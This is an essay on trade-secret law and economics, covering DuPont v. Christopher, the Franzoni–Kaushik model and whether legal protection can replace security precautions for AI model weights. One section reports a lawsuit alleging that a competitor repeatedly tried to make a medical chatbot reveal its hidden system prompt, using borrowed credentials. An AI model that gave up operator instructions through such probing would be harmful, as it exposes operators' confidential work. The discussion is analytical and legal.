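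Dow pointed out that trade-secret law would forbid a competitor to take the same photographs. Chief Justice Burger replied that the law of unfair competition does not set the limits of the Fourth Amendment. He added that even trade-secret law forbids such photographs only if the photographer intends to use the secrets they show, so an airline passenger or a mapmaker could take the photographs freely.

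The decision therefore left DuPont's rule unchanged, but it shows how much the rule's protection depends on who takes the photographs. A defence was no more affordable for Dow than for DuPont. Dow could presumably have sued a competitor for taking the pictures, but it would have had to pay for a cover to stop the agency from taking them.

Satellite images have since made the example of the mapmaker more important. Lemley doubts that it would be illegal today to look at pictures of DuPont's plant on Google Earth, and he cites Kevin Werbach on whether courts would still decide the original case the same way now that technology has changed expectations of privacy. Unlike Burger's mapmaker, a competitor who studied the images to learn DuPont's process would intend to use the secret. But anyone could see the images for free, so a court might well say that the process was no longer secret. If Lemley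 is right, DuPont would have no affordable way to block the view and no legal remedy against the competitor.

A federal appeals court was more willing to protect published information in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). Compulife had a database of life-insurance premiums and let the public get individual quotes from it for free on a website. Its competitors used an automated program to collect more than 43 million quotes, enough to copy part of the database. The trial court found no misappropriation, partly because anyone could get the quotes. The appeals court sent the case back, comparing the program to the airplane in *DuPont*. It reasoned that Compulife had invited people to look up as many quotes as a person could, but that collecting far more than that might still be improper. Compulife won at a second trial, and the appeals court upheld that result in 2024.

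The comparison with the airplane is imperfect because DuPont could have stopped the photographers only by building an expensive roof, whereas a website can limit how many quotes each visitor requests. Such limits are not foolproof, but they are surely cheaper than roofing a chemical plant. If owners had to show that they had no reasonable defence, Compulife's case would have been weaker than DuPont's. Lemley's point about sharing supports the decision better. Without legal protection against wholesale copying, Compulife might have closed the website, and people shopping for insurance would have lost a useful service.

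### A chatbot's instructions

A reasonable defence is harder to define when the product is supposed to answer questions. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about medical research. Like many chatbots, it works from a system prompt, written instructions from its operator that users normally do not see. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and one of its founders of trying dozens of times to make the chatbot reveal these instructions. OpenEvidence gave full access only to licensed medical professionals, and it alleged that the founder had registered with someone else's professional credentials.

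OpenEvidence admitted that it did not know how much Pathway had obtained. According to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*, Pathway asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the suit, arguing that it rested solely on speculation and was an attempt to thwart competition.

The court never decided the matter. Another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the case. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in a separate suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). On 15 October 2026 all three companies told a federal judge that they had agreed in principle to settle (Manganis, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*, 2026). Five days later, Hughes reported that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled (*OpenEvidence, Doximity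 settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

OpenEvidence had anticipated the argument that it should have protected itself better. It said that it used contracts, access restrictions and technical safeguards, but that a chatbot also has to respond to whatever its users type. This resembles Posner's point about the engineers huddled over one drawing. A chatbot that refused every question that might be a trick would be secure but of little use to doctors. But OpenEvidence could have checked more carefully who was registering, at the risk of annoying some doctors. It could also have kept its most valuable ideas out of the instructions, if the chatbot could work without them. A trial might have shown how burdensome these measures would have been.

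It is also unclear whether the instructions were secret. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of the suit, but also notes that if a model reveals information easily, that may be a sign the information is not secret. Two lawyers, Gershenson and Pope, write in *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) that courts usually protect the visible features of software much less than its hidden workings. A chatbot blurs that distinction because a user may be able to reach the hidden workings by typing into the visible interface.

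The alleged use of false credentials would have made OpenEvidence's case easier than DuPont's, because the statute already lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A harder case would be a licensed doctor who worked for a competitor, registered honestly, and got the chatbot's instructions by asking for them. If she had not promised to refrain from seeking them, OpenEvidence would need a rule like the one in DuPont v. Christopher. It would have to persuade a court that her questions were a form of espionage and that it could not reasonably have built a chatbot that declined to answer them.

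## The sceptics: when the savings may not justify the law

The licensed doctor in the last example had promised OpenEvidence nothing and broken no other law, so the company could sue her only under a separate law of trade secrets. Robert Bone, a law professor at the University of Texas, doubts that there should be one. In a 1998 article he argued that nobody had found a convincing reason to protect trade secrets beyond what other branches of law already do, and he recommended leaving their protection mostly to contract. He was still sceptical in *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* (Bone 2014), written after other scholars had replied to him.

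### What contract and tort already do

Bone wrote in 1998 that people who defend trade-secret law as efficient either ignore the legal system around it or leave out some of its costs. Lemley quotes the passage and takes it seriously, but disagrees.

Without state trade-secret statutes, an employer could still sue an employee who broke a written promise of secrecy, and a factory owner could still sue a burglar for trespass. In the 2010 review of federal cases, the wrongdoer was an employee or business partner more than 85 per cent of the time, and the owner could have asked most of those people to sign a secrecy agreement.

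Therefore, only savings that contract and tort would not have produced count in favour of trade-secret law. Suppose a company would spend $1 million a year on guarding its secrets if it had no legal remedy, $300,000 if courts enforced its contracts and punished trespass, and $250,000 if they also enforced trade-secret law. Trade-secret law then saves $50,000, the difference between the last two figures. Comparing the first figure with the last would overstate the saving as $750,000. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this section that have no source.) Burger's list of costs in *Kewanee* can lead readers to make this mistake, because he was describing companies with no remedy against disloyal employees.

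The law may not save companies much on contracts either, because courts give weight to them. Written Description's *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface* (2018), a blog post about Deepa Varadarajan's article of the same name, cites a study of state cases which found that confidentiality agreements with employees and business partners were the most important factor when courts decided whether an owner had taken reasonable measures.

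Trade-secret law makes people like the Christophers liable when contract and tort would not. Friedman, Landes and Posner approved of this because it might save companies from building roofs, but Bone thinks nothing justifies it. Written Description quotes him as writing that the law beyond contract exists in a "normative vacuum", where judges treat it as a "relatively open-ended delegation of authority to police the morality of commercial relationships". That describes Goldberg's appeal to commercial morality fairly well.

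The addition also seems to matter rarely, since Oswald found no other published opinion in fifty years that held anyone liable for such spying. Unless the rule itself deters the spies, dropping it would lead companies to build few extra roofs.

Bone also wants defenders of the law to count what it costs to run. In the earlier example, legal protection let DuPont do without a $2 million roof and left it with a 10 per cent chance of theft. If every theft led to a trial that cost the two sides $3.5 million, the expected cost of litigation would be $350,000, and the law would still save far more than it cost.

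The law would be worth much less if DuPont could seldom find out who had taken its secret. Spies who expect to get away with it would keep spying, so the law might reduce the chance of theft from an open site only from 50 to 40 per cent. A roof that cut the chance to 5 per cent would then save $3.5 million in expected losses, and DuPont would build it. The law would not have saved the cost of the roof, and it would have added the cost of occasional lawsuits.

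Some of those lawsuits will be against people who did nothing wrong. A rival who discovered the same process independently may have to spend a good deal on lawyers to prove it.

### The replies

Lemley thinks a serious weakness of Bone's proposal is that contract law does not cover a stranger who hacks into a company's computers, or a competitor who knowingly buys what the hacker found.

Written Description gives the example of Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, which sued Uber over an engineer Uber had hired away. Waymo alleged that he had brought 14,000 confidential files with him, and the companies settled. Waymo had no contract with Uber, but under trade-secret law it could ask a court to stop Uber from using the information. Tort law might fill part of the gap left by contract law, because persuading someone to break a contract can itself be a tort. But a company that bought the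 files after the engineer had taken them would not have persuaded him to break his contract.

The same case shows why a stronger remedy isn't always better. According to Written Description, if Waymo had won at trial, the court might have stopped Uber's entire self-driving operation for years. That would have protected Waymo's secrets but also removed a competitor.

Lemley defends trade-secret law but concedes a good deal about *Christopher*. He agrees with Bone that if "improper means" covers only acts that are already illegal, trade-secret law adds nothing to existing doctrine. If it covers more, a court has to explain what is wrong with the additional acts, and he does not think Goldberg did. Spying is not improper merely because it costs little and preventing it costs a lot. Walking through a rival's shop to learn its prices also costs little and is hard to prevent, yet it is plainly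 lawful.

He relies instead on the claims that the law encourages companies to invent and to share what they know. On invention, he points out that an inventor might wait four years for a patent, while trade-secret protection is immediate. A large patent case that goes to trial costs each side a median of $5 million, nearly three times as much as a trade-secret case. Patents also do not cover customer lists or the knowledge that an experiment failed.

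Bone replied in 2014 that it was unclear how much this added. Companies already have commercial reasons to compile customer lists, and stronger secrecy can draw investment away from inventions they could have patented. Risch, who defends trade-secret law, is closer to Bone than to Lemley on this point, and calls the incentive to innovate "a very minor justification". If Risch is right, the savings on precautions and spying have to justify the law almost by themselves. According to Ottoz and Cugno's *Choosing the Scope of Trade Secret Law when Secrets Complement Patents* (2010), Risch and Lemley think the savings are enough to justify the law, while Bone disagrees.

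Risch's client in China is better evidence of those savings than Lemley's summary suggests. In Risch's own account, which Written Description quotes, the client installed fingerprint scanners and email filters in China but not at its American offices, and the only reason was that it did not expect to be able to enforce trade-secret rights in China. But the American offices may have held less valuable secrets. The example also does not test Bone's proposal, under which courts would still enforce contracts, because a client that distrusts Chinese courts over trade secrets probably distrusts them over contracts too.

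Relying on contract might not even give competitors more freedom. Varadarajan argues that companies use contracts to escape the limits of trade-secret law, for instance by restricting the use of information that is not secret, forbidding customers to reverse engineer a product, or preventing employees from joining competitors. Written Description is not convinced that this is a serious problem. Companies also write these contracts already, under trade-secret law, so keeping the law does not prevent them. Lemley makes a better version of the argument, about tort. He wants trade-secret law, which requires secrecy, to displace vaguer claims such as unjust enrichment, which courts might otherwise use to give companies control over public information.

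Bone complained that some later defences of the argument about precautions "simply reassert the benefit" and do not deal with the costs of detection and litigation. This is only partly fair to Lemley, who compared the cost of suing with the cost of guarding secrets. Bone also objected to describing trade-secret law as a way of spreading knowledge. A business partner who learns a secret in confidence may profit from it but cannot teach it to anyone else.

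Bone concluded that broad protection is desirable only if its benefits to society exceed its costs, and that nobody has the evidence to say whether they do. That seems right, but nobody has measured how companies would behave under his alternative, contract alone, so the lack of evidence does not favour that either. He recognises the difficulty, and asks what to do when only a law's consequences could justify it and nobody can predict them reliably.

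The savings may justify some parts of trade-secret law but not others. Where it overlaps with contract and tort, keeping it probably does little harm, because most of the conduct it forbids would be unlawful anyway. But the rule in *Christopher* imposes liability on people who broke no other law and may not have known they were doing anything wrong, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence before extending it.

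### A model of the contest

Franzoni and Kaushik (2015), in *The optimal scope of trade secrets law*, built a model that weighs the savings against a cost that Friedman, Landes and Posner mentioned but left out of their equations, the loss of competition when a secret stays secret. An innovator has a secret that lets it make a new product. It spends money to guard the secret while a rival spends money to uncover it. The chance that the secret leaks is

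(1 − t) × xR / (xI + xR)

where xI is the innovator's effort, xR is the rival's, and *t* is the strength of the law, from 0 for no protection to 1 for perfect protection. If the law does nothing and both make the same effort, the chance of a leak is 50 per cent. If the innovator makes three times the rival's effort, the chance falls to 25 per cent. A law with *t* = 0.6 would then cut it to 10 per cent.

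Each unit of guarding costs *c* and each unit of spying costs *s*. If the secret holds, the innovator earns the monopoly profit πm. If it leaks, the two companies each earn the smaller duopoly profit πd. The innovator therefore has πm − πd to lose and the rival has πd to gain. Each increases its effort until one more dollar of it brings in only one more dollar of expected profit. Solving for both at once gives the chance of a leak without any law, called φ:

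φ = c / (c + s(πm/πd − 1))

A leak is more likely if guarding is expensive or spying is cheap. Together the two companies spend (1 − t) × φ(1 − φ) × πm. Stronger law reduces guarding and spying by the same percentage, so the companies spend less but neither gains an advantage.

Making the law slightly stronger has three effects in the model. The innovator expects more profit and so tries harder to invent, which also benefits consumers. The companies spend less on guarding and spying, a saving proportional to φ(1 − φ)πm. And the innovator is more likely to keep its monopoly, which costs society φ(Wd − Wm), where Wd and Wm are the sum of profits and consumers' gains under duopoly and monopoly. Franzoni and Kaushik call these the innovation, expenditure and competition effects.

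In one of their cases, the companies sell identical products that cost nothing to make, and the price is 1 minus the quantity sold. A monopolist sells half a unit at a price of one half, for a profit of 1/4, and consumers gain 1/8. After a leak, the companies compete as in the Cournot model, each choosing how much to produce given the other's output. Each then earns 1/9, and consumers gain 2/9. Competition therefore raises the total from 0.375 to about 0.444, a gain to society of about 0.069.

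If guarding and spying are equally expensive, φ is 4/9, or about 0.44. Without legal protection the companies would spend about 0.062 on the contest, a quarter of the monopoly profit. A law that prevented every leak would save all of this but lose a 0.44 chance of gaining 0.069 from competition, which is worth about 0.031. The saving is twice the loss, so the law is worth having even if it does nothing for innovation.

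Bone's objection about litigation costs can be added to this result. If the monopoly profit is $10 million, the law saves about $2.5 million in contest spending and costs about $1.2 million in lost competition, for a net gain of about $1.2 million. If about one secret in three led to a trial costing $3.5 million, the trials would cancel that gain. For a secret worth $1 million, the net gain is only about $120,000, and a single trial would cancel the gains from 28 such secrets. Companies would presumably spend less on suing over a small secret, but the objection is still clearly stronger for small secrets.

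The result also depends on how expensive spying is compared with guarding. The table applies Franzoni and Kaushik's formulas to the same Cournot case.

| Cost of spying compared with guarding | Chance of a leak without law | Spending that perfect law would save | Gain from competition that it would forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| 4/13 | 0.72 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
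| 1/10 | 0.89 | 0.025 | 0.062 |

Leaving innovation aside, Franzoni and Kaushik find that the weakest law is best if spying costs less than 4/13 as much as guarding, because the loss of competition then exceeds the saving.

When spying is very cheap and guarding very expensive, the innovator mostly gives up guarding, and the rival can succeed without spending much. Little money is wasted, so strong law saves little. But it prevents many leaks, each of which would have lowered prices.

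### What the model implies for DuPont

Goldberg thought the high cost of a roof was a reason to protect DuPont. In Franzoni and Kaushik's model, the argument about waste is weaker when guarding is expensive and spying is cheap. A company will not build a roof it finds too expensive, so the law cannot save it that money.

Suppose again that a $2 million roof would have cut the chance of a leak to 5 per cent. The model then counts the roof as nineteen times the effort of the spy's flight, so guarding that matched the flight's effort would cost about $105,000. Spying would fall below the 4/13 threshold if the flight and an engineer's work on the photographs together cost less than about $32,000. That seems likely, since the flight involved two local photographers taking sixteen pictures from a plane.

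The calculation is rough because the model does not fit DuPont's situation very well. In the model, a company can vary its effort by small amounts, but a partial roof may be useless. The model's innovator is also the only seller of a new product, whereas DuPont already had competitors in methanol and its secret was a better way of making it. A leak would have given one of them an improved process without ending a monopoly, so consumers might have gained less than in the Cournot case.

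The best strength of law also depends on how intensely the two companies would compete after a leak. If they would fix prices, consumers would gain nothing from the leak, so strong law would save the money spent on spying and guarding without any loss. If they would compete so fiercely that the rival expected almost no profit, the rival would spy little, but the innovator would guard its monopoly closely. Strong law is best here too, because the savings on guarding exceed the loss from reduced competition. Weak law is best only when competition would be at an intermediate level and spying is cheap enough. Franzoni and Kaushik also find that the law should be weaker when the rival would sell a noticeably different product, since consumers would then gain more from the leak and the innovator would lose less. This finding helps DuPont's case, because methanol from one plant is much like methanol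 from another.

In the model, the strongest argument for DuPont is the effect on innovation. If the cost of research rises with the square of its chance of success, a company expecting 10 per cent more profit makes itself 10 per cent more likely to succeed. Under this assumption, Franzoni and Kaushik find that full protection is best in the Cournot case, however cheap spying is. But according to their formula, if spying costs nothing, the gain from more innovation exactly equals the loss of competition at full protection, so if research responded slightly less to profit, less than full protection would be best.

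Goldberg's own reason, that espionage would dampen "the spirit of inventiveness", therefore supports the decision better in this model than the economists' argument about waste. But his reason depends on how much companies' research responds to stronger law, and the evidence is mixed. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite reported that other studies tended to find more research spending under stronger law. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu, 2017) found that stronger law reduced innovation. It studied inevitable disclosure, a doctrine under which a court can keep an employee from taking a similar job with a direct competitor because he could not help revealing secrets there.

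Contigiani and colleagues thought that inventors who could not easily change jobs had less reason to show other employers how good they were. Part of the decline also seemed to come from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, and those inventions were not completely lost. Their result has limited relevance to DuPont, since a rule against aerial photography does not stop anyone from changing jobs. But it shows that a stronger law can make employees less inventive even if it makes their employer's secrets more profitable.

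### What the model leaves out

Franzoni and Kaushik acknowledge that their model leaves out several things. The innovator in the model never licenses the secret, although trade-secret law makes licensing easier. Nor can the innovator choose a patent instead, so the model leaves out the cost to society when strong trade-secret law draws companies away from patents, which would require them to disclose their inventions. It also omits the possibility that a secret dies with its owner, as Stradivari's violin-making methods did.

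The model also leaves out the cost of courts and lawyers, which makes strong law look better. It leaves out engineers who work badly because their employer has told them only half of a process, which makes strong law look worse, since Lemley counts preventing this problem among the law's main benefits.

The model also assumes that law and precautions are substitutes. Because the law reduces the chance of a leak by the same percentage whatever the companies do, it always makes guarding less worthwhile. Cameras that help an owner identify and sue a thief would not fit this assumption, so the model cannot show whether Friedman, Landes and Posner were right to expect stronger law to reduce precautions.

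Ottoz and Cugno consider a different saving, on duplicated research. In their model, a company's patent expires, and a competitor tries to work out by lawful means the part of the technology that the company has kept secret. Broader trade-secret law makes this harder, for instance by preventing the competitor from hiring the company's staff, so the competitor puts less effort into it. Under some conditions, society saves more on duplicated research than consumers lose from weaker competition. Ottoz and Cugno note that this result depends heavily on how they assume the law affects the difficulty of copying. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 paper's case for reverse engineering, that people who take products apart often improve them.

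Franzoni and Kaushik count only the companies' profits and consumers' gains, so the leak itself never makes society worse off in their model. This would be badly wrong for secrets whose misuse could seriously harm other people. In the Cournot case, competition adds 0.069 to society's total, or about 28 per cent of the monopoly profit. If a secret is worth $10 million to its owner and its misuse would do more than about $2.8 million of harm to others, a leak would make society worse off despite the lower prices. There would then be no threshold below which weak law was best, because preventing leaks would itself benefit society.

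That conclusion holds only if stronger law makes leaks rarer. In the model it always does, because the rival cuts its spying by the same percentage as the innovator cuts its guarding. But in the earlier roof example it did not, because DuPont responded to legal protection by leaving its site open.

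## The case that trade-secret law can spare AI developers some precautions

A company that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) can protect the weights by giving very few people access to them. It can divide its researchers into teams that know little of one another's work, turn away outside researchers, and run the model only on computers it owns. These measures slow the company down. If the threat of a lawsuit or prison deterred most thieves, the company could safely relax these precautions, much as DuPont could leave its building site uncovered.

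The argument follows naturally from what Friedman, Landes, Posner and Lemley wrote, but they were not writing about AI models, and no well-known scholar or official seems to advocate it. Practising lawyers come closest. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports their view that AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property law protects AI technologies relatively little. That explains why companies sue, but does not show that they take fewer precautions as a result.

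### Weights as trade secrets

Unpublished weights easily fit the legal definition of a trade secret. They are technical information, and they are valuable because competitors do not have them. A rival with a copy could undercut the developer's prices, since it would have no training costs to recover. Weights no longer qualify once the developer publishes them for anyone to download.

Lemley's argument works best for inventions that customers cannot discover from the product, such as a model's weights. Customers receive the model's answers but never its weights, and in practice they cannot reconstruct all the weights from the answers. Gershenson and Pope also observe that courts protect the hidden workings of software more readily than its visible features, which favours the developer. However, customers can use the answers to train a cheaper imitation. A developer worried about this will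 keep spending money to prevent it, however well the law protects the weights.

Theft of weights should also be easier to prove than theft of most secrets. Two companies can independently discover the same chemical process, but two training runs will practically never produce the same billions of numbers. If a rival's file matches the developer's, someone copied it. A court would not need to infer theft from the developer's precautions, as Posner did from Rockwell's vault. But the developer would have trouble getting the rival's file to compare if the rival used the weights privately, and further training could disguise the copying.

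The developer would still have to show that it took reasonable measures to keep its secrets. For weights, these would presumably include restricting who can copy the file, recording who does, and requiring confidentiality agreements from staff and from any company that hosts the model. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, gives some idea of what satisfies a jury, although he took secrets other than weights.

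### Departing staff and the Ding case

The law can reach thieves most easily when they are employees. Their employer knows who they are, has their signed confidentiality agreements, and can often tell from its records which files they opened.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Within a month, a young Chinese technology company offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Over the following year, he took more than 1,000 files and founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He pasted the files' contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

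The stolen secrets were designs for Google's AI chips and for the machines and software that combine thousands of them into a supercomputer, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes. They did not include any model weights.

Google had guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors. It required two-factor login, logged file transfers, limited network access for staff travelling to China, and compared login locations with badge records to catch impossible combinations. Employees signed a promise of secrecy and took training in protecting trade secrets. Prosecutors also alleged that only people whose jobs involved these secrets could open them.

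However, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury Google had not taken reasonable measures. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labelled its confidential files incoherently. In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

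The verdict is less reassuring than it first appears for companies that let many employees see their secrets. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026) summarises a filing in which Ding's lawyers said the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets proven. If they are right, the most widely shared documents may have been among the 97. In any case, a developer would have little reason to let 160,000 people copy its weights.

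Google took nineteen months to discover the main theft. In early December 2023 it noticed Ding uploading more files from China. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and did not mention the thousand files he had taken earlier. At the end of the month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge so that he would appear to be at the office. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

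The records and cameras did not stop Ding from taking the files, but prosecutors would have had a much harder case without them. This evidence-gathering resembles the $300,000 camera system in the earlier example, which was worth buying only because DuPont could sue. A developer that relies on the law should therefore expect to spend more on recording who copies its weights, even if it spends less on restricting its own researchers' access to them.

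Ding's punishment was much lighter than the statutory maximum. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August 2026 because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Each of the seven remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison. The defence asked for three months of home confinement. Its memorandum, summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that the proper range was zero to six months. Chhabria thought that range too low. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that on 1 September he sentenced Ding to twelve months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

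Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The total is a little over fourteen months' salary at the Chinese company that offered him a job in 2022. An engineer who hopes to found a company with what he takes might accept that risk, especially if he expects to be abroad before anyone notices.

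The penalties may still change. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. On 19 October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and promised to respond with unspecified measures.

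### Rivals

A rival company usually has more to lose than an engineer because it can pay large damages and a court can order it to stop selling a product built on stolen weights. Two suits against OpenAI suggest which kinds of theft the law covers well.

Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* reports that xAI, Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, and on 15 June she dismissed an amended version for good. By then, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, the claim had narrowed to one recruiting presentation in which an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, had allegedly disclosed techniques for training Grok 4. Lin held that passively receiving a secret is not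 misappropriation. She also found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew or had reason to know they were hearing a trade secret.

The ruling makes economic sense because a company liable for whatever a job candidate volunteered would have to police every interview. Friedman, Landes and Posner gave much the same reason for leaving the loss from accidental disclosure with the owner. But the ruling also gives a developer little protection from the new employer when a recruit talks too much, though the developer can still sue the recruit. xAI has a separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

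Weights are easier to protect than techniques in this respect. A rival that ran a stolen model could not claim that it had only received the file, because running the model uses the secret. The developer would still have to prove that the rival knew, or should have known, where the file came from.

Apple's suit, filed on 10 July 2026, alleges much more active conduct. Apple says a former engineer kept his work laptop, used a software bug to get into Apple's network, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also says OpenAI's chief hardware officer told job candidates to bring parts and prototypes to their interviews. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple alleged that at least eleven more former employees had kept or used its information. OpenAI has said it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

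Apple's claims are about hardware, while xAI's were about source code and training methods, and OpenEvidence's were about a chatbot's instructions. None of these suits tests how a court would treat stolen weights.

xAI's experience also shows how hard it can be to sue on suspicion. After the first dismissal xAI asked for six months to look for evidence, but the court refused because a plaintiff must investigate before it sues. A developer that suspected a rival of privately running its model would face the same difficulty, since the proof would be on the rival's computers. On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Hours later, as Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, recounts, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. A company can evidently spend that much defending itself in a case that never reaches trial, which supports Bone's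 complaint that advocates of trade-secret law undercount the cost of lawsuits.

### Contractors and cloud hosts

Many developers rent computing from cloud companies, whose data centres then hold the developers' weights. The cloud company may also be a competitor. Google, for example, trains its own Gemini models and leases part of its AI supercomputers to other companies, which train and run their models on them. Without legal protection, a developer might build its own data centre rather than put its weights on a competitor's machines, like the owner in *Kewanee* who builds a new factory because he cannot trust a manufacturer with his process.

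If the law protects a developer's model weights, a cloud company is among the easiest potential thieves to deter. The developer knows where to find the company and has a contract with it, and the company would probably lose many other customers if a court found that it had copied one customer's weights.

A contract with a host or supplier does not bind anyone who tricks them. Apple alleges that OpenAI got one of Apple's suppliers to perform a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading the supplier into believing Apple had agreed. Lemley made much the same objection to Bone's proposal to rely on contract.

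### What a developer could stop doing

Refusing to use outside hosts is probably the precaution that the law can most easily replace. The law might also replace refusing to work with outside researchers. Researchers who look for dangerous flaws in a model sometimes need its weights, and a developer that fears a leak may turn them away. The developer then loses their findings, and other people lose the protection those findings would have given them. Lemley's point that owners ignore some of the harm their secrecy causes is therefore more persuasive here than it was for DuPont's roof.

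But a university researcher could never compensate a developer for the theft of a model worth $1 billion, and neither could most employees. The law would have to deter them by threatening their liberty and careers, because the developer could not recover its loss from them.

Limits on internal access are harder to judge. Suppose only 20 of a developer's 1,000 researchers may load the full weights, and everyone else has to ask one of them to run each experiment. The developer could let 200 people load the weights if it recorded every copy and they all knew it would prosecute a thief. (These figures, and any others in this section without a source, are invented.) But each additional person with access gives an outside hacker another account to break into, and a hacker may be much harder to identify than an employee.

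Splitting research teams seems the hardest precaution to justify dropping. It mainly protects what researchers remember, such as training methods and the results of failed experiments. In 2024 California strengthened its ban on noncompete agreements, and its courts have refused to treat an employee's use of his own knowledge for a new employer as misappropriation. A developer there might reasonably keep dividing knowledge of its methods among teams while relaxing its rules about the weights, which nobody can memorise.

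Measurements of how much these restrictions slow AI research are hard to find. The closest evidence is Andreicovici and colleagues' study of information sharing, which covers companies in general and does not measure the speed of research. Even a small delay could be expensive. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on researchers and the computers they use, a restriction that wastes 4 per cent of their time costs $40 million.

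### A restriction that costs $40 million

Suppose that the developer's weights are worth $1 billion to it and that this restriction is meant to prevent theft by departing staff and rivals. Without legal protection, the restriction would cut the chance of such a theft from 10 to 2 per cent. With legal protection, the law would already deter most of these people, so the restriction would cut the chance only from 2 to 1 per cent. The example leaves out foreign states and any harm to people other than the developer.

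| | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Cost of restriction | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal protection, no restriction | 10% | $100 million | none | $100 million |
| No legal protection, restriction | 2% | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Legal protection, no restriction | 2% | $20 million | none | $20 million |
| Legal protection, restriction | 1% | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |

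The restriction saves $80 million in expected losses without the law but only $10 million with it, so the developer drops the restriction when the law applies. The developer's total cost then falls from $60 million to $20 million. Legal protection led DuPont to accept a higher risk of theft in the earlier example, but here the risk stays at 2 per cent because the law prevents as many of these thefts as the restriction would have.

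This requires the law to deter four fifths of the people who would otherwise have stolen the weights. If it deterred only two fifths, the chance of theft without the restriction would be 6 per cent. The developer would then keep the restriction, because it would save $50 million. We cannot tell from Ding's case which figure is more realistic, because he went ahead despite the law but nobody knows how many other engineers considered doing the same and decided against it.

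A court could also undo the saving by requiring the restriction as a reasonable measure. To avoid this, it would have to count only the $10 million that the restriction saves when the law is in force, as with DuPont's roof.

If the weights were worth $5 billion, cutting the chance of theft from 2 to 1 per cent would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, and the developer would keep the restriction even with legal protection. The law is therefore more likely to replace a given precaution for an older or less capable model, whose weights are worth less, than for the developer's best one.

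## The case that it cannot replace security for frontier model weights

The developer in the last example dropped a $40 million restriction because the law already deterred most of the departing staff and rivals who might have stolen its weights. But foreign states may want the weights too, and their agents have much less to fear from an American court. A theft could also injure people who have no claim to the weights and would receive none of the damages. (As before, figures without a source are invented.)

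### Attackers and security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and security staff from AI companies, about protecting frontier model weights from theft (RAND, 2024). It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and described five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it and should stop one more class of attacker.

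The last column of the table is not RAND's. It is an inference about how much each group has to fear from the law.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Likely deterrent effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Strong if the owner can identify them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weak if they are anonymous or abroad |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Strong for employees, weaker for the others |
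| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies | Slight |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Slight or none |

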